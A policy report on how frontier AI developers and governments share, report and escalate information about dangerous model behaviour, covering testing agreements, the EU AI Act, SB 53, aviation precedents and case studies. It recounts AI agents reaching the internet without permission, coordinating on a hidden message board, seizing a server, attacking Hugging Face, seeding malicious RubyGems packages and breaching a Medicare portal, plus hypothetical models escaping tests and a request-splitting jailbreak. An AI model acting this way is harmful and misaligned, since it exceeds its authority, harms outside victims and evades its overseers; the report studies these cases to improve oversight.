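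Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got around them. If a model with its safeguards on refused to attack hospital software, for example, testers would learn only that the safeguards worked that time. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a group that CAISI convenes.

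In return, the companies get expert testing. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems, and that both companies had published accounts of what they improved as a result. This is probably the best public evidence that developers gain more than goodwill from the relationship. In the model of relational contracts, such help makes the relationship more valuable, so developers have more to lose by breaking a promise.

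Less is public about what developers have promised the British institute. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reports that several companies committed to giving it "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. A company could keep that promise by providing a model either two months or two days before release.

The figure of 40 evaluations is also hard to interpret because NIST does not say how many models the evaluations covered, how long the testers had, or how often their findings led a developer to change or delay a model.

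The American agreements, as NIST has announced them, do not require a company to hand over its own test records, explain how it trained a model or report accidents during training. They also set no minimum number of days for testing. The announcements do not reproduce the agreements themselves, so the actual terms may be stricter. In the hospital example, the developer sent its test records on day 2 because the two sides had agreed to this months earlier. Without that agreement, the testers might still have found that the safeguards failed, but they could not have known that an earlier version of the model had tried to leave its test environment.

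A second gap is that a promise to let officials test each model before release might never apply to models a company doesn't plan to release. OpenAI says the internal model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was "not intended for public release".

The White House's testing framework, which officials completed in August 2026, might fill some of these gaps, but outsiders cannot check. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing four federal agencies for records about the framework. In *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), El-Mallawany, a lawyer at the non-profit, writes that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who has agreed to it or its legal basis, even though officials reportedly acknowledged that it is not classified. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but CBS News'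 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

El-Mallawany's declaration also shows that voluntary sharing can depend on legislation. In July 2026 the administration, which prefers voluntary measures, launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies exchange and fix software vulnerabilities. It appears to rely on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information, and that law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. A senior White House official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

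### Three jobs that need separate channels

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that this leads to badly designed rules. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three by who sends information, when and why.

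Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which all participants give and receive information. For example, a developer might warn officials and rival companies that splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps can defeat a common safeguard, before anyone has caused damage this way. Incident reporting is one-way: a company reports to an authority after a specific event, such as its model shutting down a hospital's computers, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage, such as cutting off the model's access, finding out which hospitals it reached and helping them recover.

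Combining these jobs can damage all of them. If an engineer mentions a worrying test result at a monthly meeting with officials, and the law treats her remark as a formal report that starts a deadline, the company will send a lawyer to the next meeting instead. An incident report also has to arrive quickly, when the company may not yet know what went wrong, so a rule that demands a full explanation within a day or two will produce guesses. And an office that receives reports may have nobody who can act on them. The Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates the ability to respond.

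Regulators can also receive too many reports. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and 1% of them trigger a monitor. If every alarm counted as an incident, this company alone would send 100 reports a day, and the European Commission's small evaluation unit would soon stop reading them. The Forum therefore wants precise definitions of a reportable incident and thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near-misses and other early signs of trouble.

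The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions. The Forum's argument about volume is still a good reason for companies not to report everything, but it is no reason to expect that they would volunteer the near-misses that matter most.

In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate those models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year brought real improvements at member companies, although this is the industry's assessment of its own project. Governments are not yet part of the agreement, and the Forum is still exploring what would be appropriate to share with them. For now, a company may learn that a competitor's safeguard has failed before any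 government official does.

### Who should receive which information

A developer could reasonably tell a government things it would never tell a competitor. Kolt and colleagues based their reporting scheme on this difference.

| Information | Government | Other developers in the scheme | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company trains its models, what it is training now and how it expects people to use them | Yes | No | No |
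| Test results, accidents, near-misses and dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards, security and internal checks, including those that failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the hospital case, officials would receive all three kinds of information, including a list of the model's training datasets and the locations of the data centers where the developer trained it. Rival developers would learn that a model had found new software flaws and that splitting a request into parts defeated its safeguards, but nothing about how the developer built the model. Outside cybersecurity experts would get the same information as the rivals and also advise officials on what to ask for.

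A developer would receive information from others only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join. Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing companies' names from some of the information their rivals see, while letting officials see the names. Companies could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith.

Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were employees. The scheme protects trade secrets well, but its weak point is the quality of what companies contribute. A developer could report a dozen trivial faults, leave out a serious one, and still count as having contributed. Kolt and his co-authors recognise the danger of incomplete reports and suggest legal penalties and approved auditors as remedies, but only for the compulsory version of the scheme, not the voluntary one.

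The line between trade secrets and safety information is also hard to draw. A new training method may make a model both safer and more useful, and rivals would then want it for commercial reasons. The paper does not settle where the line should be.

Under the scheme, an agency that receives these secrets should be able to keep them safe, understand them, act on them and stay impartial. CAISI has the technical skills, but it cannot order a developer to do anything, and former officials' accounts of its informal reporting to a White House office raise doubts about its impartiality. Kolt and colleagues would let different agencies receive different material, so a biosecurity agency might receive evidence about pathogens. That would limit the damage from a leak, but it could also mean that no agency sees all the material.

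Perhaps the hardest problem is that a duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing. A developer that never checks whether its model can help make a virus has nothing to report. Any law that requires disclosure therefore probably has to require some testing as well.

### Europe's duty to report serious incidents

In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Developers report to the AI Office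 and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Everything then depends on what counts as a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an "AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
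- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for products such as hiring software and medical devices, and didn't adapt it when they later added rules for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the research organisation Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), applies the definition to the attack on Hugging Face. It explains that nobody was hurt and that Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law. That leaves harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, a break-in to a company's servers by a swarm of AI agents therefore need not count as a serious incident.

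The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its guidelines count a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident, and give the example of a model copying itself out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, contains similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the duty is meant to ensure that regulators learn of dangers they cannot see. But neither document binds a court, and a company could argue that the Commission has added an offence that legislators left out.

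The Act also applies only to models placed on the EU market, though lawyers disagree about how far it reaches beyond them. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not on the market, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July 2026, during the incident. LawAI argues that once Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, OpenAI also had to report the internal model's part in it. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the incident.

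OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but did not report one in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. Nor has it said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain this. The company may also have decided that the incidents were not serious enough, or that no model on the EU market was involved. The duty to report was vague and the AI Office could not impose penalties at the time, so the failure to report the RubyGems incident doesn't show how companies would behave under a clear duty backed by fines.

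California's main AI safety law, SB 53, also has gaps. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require physical harm to have already happened. LawAI points out that a foreign state could steal a model's weights without creating a duty to report, as long as nobody was injured. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers more events but is voluntary. The ninth of its ten practices is "Notify Government". It also includes a "near-miss", which National Law Review describes as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

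| What happened | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt | The Commission says developers must report it, if the Act covers the model; a court might disagree | Often no duty to report | Developers are free to report it, and the agencies ask them to |
| A thief copies the weights of a model on the market, but nobody is hurt | As above | No duty to report | Not a control incident, because the thief was a person, though other cybersecurity rules may apply |
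| A model tries to escape from a test, but a monitor stops it in time | Unclear | A duty only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | A near-miss, which the agencies ask developers to share |

Even when SB 53 applies, the state learns little. A developer reporting an incident gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. State officials cannot use SB 53 to demand a follow-up. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, but they choose which assessments to do, so a company that looks for risks less carefully has less to report. Kolt and colleagues foresaw this problem of discouraged testing.

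LawAI would require developers to report observable events, such as a model getting around its controls, whether or not harm follows. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting such events and keep the evidence for five years, and state officials could compel records and testimony. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, LawAI would make developers report near-misses to California. In Europe, it would have them report near-misses that show a material increase in the risk a model poses. Requiring these reports seems better for the worst cases, because a model's near-escape reveals nearly as much about its developer's controls as an actual escape, and a company embarrassed by a near-escape has good reason to keep quiet about it.

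### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and pilots, pays for it, but NASA runs it and cannot punish anyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA removes identifying details, warns the people who can fix urgent problems and publishes many of the reports in a database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the regulator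 learns of the violation another way. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

The reporting system is good at finding confusing charts, badly worded instructions and other problems that lead even careful people to make mistakes. It cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people noticed it and did not report it. It also depends on what people in the cockpit can see. Before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, Boeing had not told pilots about the flight-control software that helped cause it. Pilots could report strange behaviour, but they could not warn anyone about the design of software they did not know existed. Only Boeing, or a regulator that had examined the design properly, could have revealed it in time.

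In aviation, confidential reports give officials information beyond what the law already requires. Airlines must report accidents, and regulators can conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, as Kolt and colleagues point out.

LawAI suggests that Europe could copy aviation's "safe harbor", which protects people from sanctions when they report incidents. At present, reporting an incident to the AI Office is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission can still investigate what the developer reported. A milder option would be for the AI Office to promise to treat companies as acting in good faith if they report all their incidents. The US Environmental Protection Agency applies a similar principle when it reduces penalties for plants that report their own violations.

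Aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy for AI. NASA can hide who wrote a report among hundreds of thousands of pilots, but with only half a dozen frontier developers, a description of the incident may be enough to identify the company. Aviation also protects the individual who reports, while a safe harbor for AI developers would protect a company that may have saved money by skipping a safeguard. A sensible version might cover near-misses and honest mistakes but exclude attacks on outsiders, much as aviation excludes accidents. It would also help if the office receiving reports had no part in punishing anyone. The United States lacks this separation, since the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, an enforcement agency, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which has told developers to report incidents.

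An AI version could instead take reports from individual engineers. They would know about failed safeguards that their managers had decided not to mention, and a large developer employs enough engineers that a report could be anonymous. The Commission's whistleblower channel is a start, but people usually use such channels to report suspected wrongdoing rather than to admit their own mistakes.

### What companies volunteer and how to find out what they keep back

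Companies have let government testers use their models, even unreleased ones with safeguards removed. They also share information about flaws with competitors under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and they have fixed problems that government testers found. In each case the company gets something useful in return, and the information does little to embarrass it.

Information about accidents during training, models that stay inside the company and tests that went badly can expose a company to lawsuits or delay a product, and outsiders often don't know enough to ask for it. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack on Hugging Face quiet, because Hugging Face could disclose it independently. The RubyGems incident also had victims, but OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office. Regulators probably need to compel companies to share this kind of information, but the public evidence consists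 of a few incidents, mostly at one company.

Regulators could collect better evidence by comparing what companies report with what someone else finds. Suppose a developer reports 12 incidents in a year. An auditor then searches the raw records of its training runs, without seeing the reports, and finds 10 incidents, 4 of which the developer had reported. This suggests that the developer reports about 40% of its incidents, which puts the total at

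12 reported ÷ 0.4 = 30 incidents

The true number of incidents may well be higher than the estimate, because the developer and the auditor are both likely to notice the most dramatic ones. Even a rough estimate would show whether reporting improved after a fine or a safe harbor took effect, but it would be hard to obtain without a law or contract that gave the auditor access to the raw records.

The European Commission may already have useful data in OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its formal requests. If those answers listed incidents that the companies' earlier, voluntary documents had left out, then compelling the companies to answer produced information that voluntary disclosure had not. The Commission could publish the number of incidents reported in each set of documents without revealing anything about the models.

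Comparing Europe with the United States might be even more informative, because the same companies deal with a compulsory system in Europe and a voluntary one in the United States. The AI Act allows EU regulators to share some of what they learn with their American counterparts, but the two sides would first need to count incidents in the same way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine what technical evidence and context AI incident reports need, and this work could help. If CAISI had records of many near-misses that the same companies had never reported to EU regulators, supporters of voluntary partnership would have strong evidence that companies are more candid with officials who cannot punish them. If EU regulators knew of more near-misses than CAISI did, it would be difficult to keep arguing that the threat of a fine makes companies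 hide information.

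## Whether warnings reach people who can act on them

Information about a dangerous model is of little use until it reaches someone who can stop a test, delay a release or protect the people at risk. In the hospital example, the chief executive heard about the failed safeguards on day 10 because the developer and the government had agreed months earlier how to escalate problems. Two real incidents at OpenAI in 2026 went much worse.

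### The parts of an escalation route

A complete escalation route has five parts:

- A trigger, which is a written description of what staff must report. It works best when it describes something people can observe, such as a model reaching the internet without permission. "A serious safety problem" leaves too much room for argument.
- A named contact on each side, with a deputy for nights and holidays.
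- A deadline at each level. If the people at one level haven't solved the problem in time, it moves up automatically.
- A person with authority to act. At the developer, this is someone who can stop a test or postpone a release. In government, it is someone who can order a delay or, where no law allows that, someone whose call the chief executive will take.
- A rule for disagreement. Suppose government testers think a safeguard fails and the developer's engineers think the test was unrealistic. If both sides must agree before the problem moves up, the less worried side decides. It is usually better to let either side send it up alone, even though managers will then see more false alarms. The rule should also settle whether the release waits in the meantime, which under a voluntary arrangement only the developer can promise.

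In the hospital example, the route has three levels.

| Level | At the developer | In government | Time limit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Engineers and security staff | Testers and agency security staff | Two days | Nobody is sure whether the finding counts |
| Managers | Head of safety | Director of the testing body | Two more days | A manager holds the finding back |
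| Executives and senior officials | Chief executive | Minister | Before the release date | They hear too late, or nobody has settled who decides |

Technical staff hesitate to report strange results because most turn out to be bugs. Colleagues may stop reading reports from an engineer who has raised many false alarms, so she waits until she is certain.

Managers often delay a warning in good faith because they want a complete account before they bother the chief executive. They may also be responsible for the launch date, which gives them another reason to wait. A reporting deadline helps with both problems because managers then have to justify keeping quiet rather than speaking up.

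A chief executive and a minister who have never discussed how to respond to a warning may each expect the other to act. Informal contact with powerful people, such as CAISI's staff reportedly have with a White House office, might get a warning through quickly, but a developer's engineers cannot rely on it in their plans.

Every extra level also adds a chance of failure. Suppose a warning must pass from an engineer to a manager, then to the chief executive, then to a minister, and each handover works 90% of the time. The warning reaches the minister only 73% of the time (0.9³). If a separate route through the testing body is equally reliable, the chance that at least one warning arrives rises to about 93% (1 − 0.27²). The real gain would be smaller, because both routes may depend on the same engineer, who may hesitate to raise the warning at all.

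### Exchanging plans before a crisis

Senior people can still lose days if they first discuss their options during the emergency. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers have planned mostly to prevent failures. Their policies state when they would tighten safeguards or withhold a model, but other companies and agencies don't know what they would do after something went wrong. His paper, in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", which would work like this:

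1. An independent panel with changing members writes a set of scenarios. In one of his examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but cannot improve itself any further.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for every scenario. The plan states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
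3. A public authority compares the plans, looking for gaps and clashes. It can restrict access to sensitive ones.
4. The participants practise the scenarios, then use what they learn from drills and real incidents to revise them.

In the hospital case, the developer might plan to tell the testing body within a day, while the testing body might plan to wait for a request from the health ministry, which has filed no plan. Someone comparing the plans would find this problem in an afternoon, months before a hospital was in danger.

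Mengesha borrows from fields that already prepare for rare disasters. Pandemic preparedness provides the duty to pass on a warning by a deadline. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. Nuclear safety provides a common vocabulary through the International Atomic Energy Agency's 0-to-7 scale, so officials in different countries don't have to debate what "serious" means during an accident. He also points to the American practice of giving each critical industry a lead agency, which establishes in advance who will convene the others.

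These precedents also show the limits of planning. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 in March 2011 and did not raise it to level 7, the highest, until a month later. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the World Health Organization did not declare an international emergency until August. Mengesha acknowledges that countries' ability to carry out the health regulations lags behind their formal commitments. He adds that AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear accidents or outbreaks, and that the older systems had decades to build trust.

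He supports his argument with an experiment on climate cooperation, in which groups stopped contributing enough to prevent a disaster when they did not know where the danger point was. The experiment supports a registry only indirectly, because a registry would tell participants about each other's plans, not where the danger point is.

The proposal's main difficulty is that companies benefit from staying vague. A clear plan limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations. Companies might also file impressive plans that they could not carry out. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to government contracts. He also suggests making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. But the bond would give a company a strong reason to deny that the trigger had been met, so someone else would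 need to judge.

A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. Mengesha thinks it could start within one country or between two countries that already work together, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. That seems worth trying even if the plans are imperfect, because an exercise is an easy way to find out that a contact has left or that nobody reads an inbox.

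### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives most of the dates needed to trace how the warnings moved.

| Date | Who knew what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued through June |
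| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline and told its supplier the next day |
| 7 July | Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the importance of the agents' messages | Hacking tests resumed |
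| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Hugging Face contained the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose | It disclosed the attack publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the attack but not of its own part in it | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI's security staff to the hacking tests | They began stopping the tests within six hours |
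| 20 July | OpenAI's staff connected their agents to the attack | They told Hugging Face that day and the public the next |

About 32 days passed between the first sighting and the June alert, and OpenAI took the server offline 8 days later. The attack began 46 days after the first sighting. OpenAI told Hugging Face 9 days after the attack began, the same day its own staff made the connection. It therefore told the victim quickly once it understood what had happened, but was slow to recognise that its agents' behaviour was an emergency.

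The decision on 27 June illustrates doubt over whether a finding counts. The alert came from a test of hacking ability, so the on-call staff probably expected activity that looked like hacking. By 5 July the evidence was much stronger, and responders acted within a day, but they treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. The leaders who needed to know that the agents were working together did not understand this when the tests resumed, and the agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

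People familiar with the investigation said the FBI knew about the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI knew it was responsible, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July. So the warning reached officials through the victim. OpenAI had briefed the European Commission by 31 July, at most 11 days after learning it was responsible.

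OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. These changes would address most of what went wrong between May and July. OpenAI's outline of the protocol includes no deadlines or government contacts.

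### The Medicare portal

The second incident happened the same summer but took much longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 18 June, the agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to be involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

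OpenAI discovered the breach of the Australian government health portal on 11 August while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not noticed it either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would examine why in its investigation.

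OpenAI then took a month to email the agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to trace what happened to the warning after that.

| Step | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal, and OpenAI finds out | 18 June to 11 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 days |
| The agency's security staff open the email | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
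| The agency confirms the fault and tells Australia's national cyber security centre | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |
| The government tells the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

The warning took 93 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, then took another 30 days to tell Australia. The government's handling took the remaining 9 days.

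Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the company's statement, says OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it gave agencies a detailed account. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical contacts. In both accounts, managers held a warning back for reasons that probably seemed sensible to them.

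OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, which the agency checked once a day. The email was about a "security vulnerability", so staff began by checking whether the flaw was real. That is normal for a tip from a stranger, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already used the flaw. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

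OpenAI could easily have found a better contact. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July, 48 days before OpenAI's email. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Either Altman's staff had failed to tell him about the breach for about three weeks, or he knew about it and the meeting was no substitute for a rule about what the two sides must tell each other.

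The damage was small, and Albanese called the incident minor. But the attack on Hugging Face took only three days. If a warning took nine days to get from a government inbox to senior officials, they would learn of a similar attack only after it was over.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators with strong legal powers can be just as slow. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The following month, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, of its supervision of the bank.

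The review found that examiners had seen many of the bank's problems. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. In August 2022 they started drafting an agreement to make the bank fix its management problems, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later. The review criticised supervisors for continuing to gather evidence and seek consensus when they should have acted.

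Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could demand its records and had legal powers to make it change, but they kept waiting for more evidence. This suggests that compulsory access may not be enough to solve the problem in AI. The bank was too small for the large-bank programme that ARI takes as its model, but permanent inspectors at an AI developer could easily develop the same habit of waiting for one more test result.

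Slow escalation was only part of the failure. The review first blamed the bank's managers and directors, but it also criticised looser rules and a shift towards less assertive supervision. Faster action in August 2022 might not have saved the bank, but it would have given managers several more months to reduce the danger.

### Which changes would have saved time

Comparing the three cases shows that no single feature would have helped everywhere.

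| Delay | What would probably have shortened it | What would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents misbehave, but tests continue (26 May to 5 July) | A trigger for unauthorised internet access, and a manager with a duty to stop the test | A government contact, if staff did not think there was anything to report |
| OpenAI does not know its agents are attacking Hugging Face (11 to 19 July) | Monitoring that raises an alarm during the test | A deadline that starts when the company finds out |
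| OpenAI does not know about the Medicare breach (54 days) | The same monitoring, or better detection by Services Australia | A faster route to ministers |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia (30 days) | A short deadline for a first notice, even an incomplete one | A round-the-clock inbox in Canberra |
| The warning moves through the Australian government (9 days) | A named contact, and a rule that an AI break-in goes straight to the national cyber security centre | Fines for the developer |
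| Bank examiners draft an agreement (7 months) | A deadline, and one official who must decide when it expires | More information |

In the Medicare case, suppose OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 2 days of finding the breach, and the government had then followed the four-day route from the hospital example. The Prime Minister's office would have heard after 54 + 2 + 4 = 60 days instead of 93. That is a worthwhile improvement, but 54 days would still have passed before anyone knew about the breach.

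The Hugging Face case was different, because people at OpenAI had seen warning signs. If the team that saw the agents' behaviour in late May had been required to report it to someone who could stop the tests, that person would have had more than six weeks to act before the attack. Stopping the test on 27 June, and keeping it stopped until senior staff understood the agents' messages, would still have left two weeks before the attack. A clear rule about when to report warning signs or stop a test might therefore have prevented the attack, whereas in the Medicare case an escalation route could only have shortened the wait afterwards.

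A registry of exchanged plans would have helped most with the Medicare email. If the plans had covered an agent entering a foreign government's computers, OpenAI would have had to decide in advance whom to call, and Australia would have had to decide who should answer. The registry would have done little about the on-call decision in June unless the plans also covered early signs of trouble inside the company.

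Short deadlines do risk the guesswork and excess reports that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. One way to limit the guesswork is for the company to send a few facts immediately, then correct and explain them later. Kwon now accepts this approach, telling the inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The Australian government has since accepted a recommendation to require reporting within a fixed time and give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. HeadTopics notes that the length of that period is still unclear.

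There is some evidence that OpenAI can warn governments faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The better monitoring probably saved more time than the new attitude to disclosure, since in June the company could not have reported a breach it had not noticed. But the New South Wales alert is a single case, described by the company itself, and it happened about a week after the Medicare breach became front-page news in Australia.

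## Whether cooperation makes decisions faster

Once a warning reaches someone with authority, that person still has to decide what to do. Whether cooperation speeds this up depends on what "fast" means:

- **Decision time** is how long the people in charge take to choose.
- **Time to take effect** is how long it takes before their choice changes what a developer does.
- **Correction time** is how long a wrong decision lasts before someone reverses it.

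An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the hospital example, the chief executive can postpone the release within minutes of hearing the warning, with immediate effect. But if the testers were wrong and the safeguards were fine, hospitals that could have used the model to find their own security flaws will go without it until somebody notices the mistake. The White House Accord is instead slow to take effect. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, but the first implementation dates that CNA reports fall on 31 December, 93 days later.

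### Talks, rules and consent

An American agency making a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This often takes more than a year, and companies can then challenge the rule in court. New laws can take even longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce it against developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later.

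Talks can be much quicker because nobody has to follow these steps. When President Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, he gave them 60 days, and they finished on time. Comparing this with the AI Act somewhat exaggerates the speed advantage of talks, since the Act covers many kinds of AI besides frontier models and, unlike the American framework, creates duties that a court can enforce.

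Negotiating can also take longer than imposing rules, because every party must consent. Suppose six developers and one agency must all approve a testing standard, and each has a 90% chance of being ready to sign within a month. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all seven will be ready that month is about 48% (0.9⁷). A developer that gains from delay can stall without refusing by repeatedly asking for another meeting.

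A regulator has to spend years getting legal powers, but it can then act without anyone's agreement. In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. So talks probably save the most time when no rules exist yet, and legal powers save the most when a developer and a regulator disagree about a particular model. This fits Ansell and Gash's view that collaboration is a poor strategy when an agency must decide quickly.

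### The steps in Executive Order 14409

The June order is Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its full text, under which a review would go like this:

1. **Benchmark.** Several departments build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and decide how well a model must do on them to need closer attention.
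2. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development has reached that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. **Government access.** The developer can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to anyone else outside the company. Officials must protect the developer's secrets.
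4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations that get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. The process also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not become a covered model.

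The 30-day period was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CBS News reports that the president had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation.

The limit applies only to government access. The order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, and no limit on how long trusted partners can have the model before everyone else. In the hospital example, the developer had planned to release the model on day 15. Suppose it asks for a decision on day 2 and the NSA takes five days. Thirty days of government access would then end on day 37, and two more weeks with trusted partners would end on day 51.

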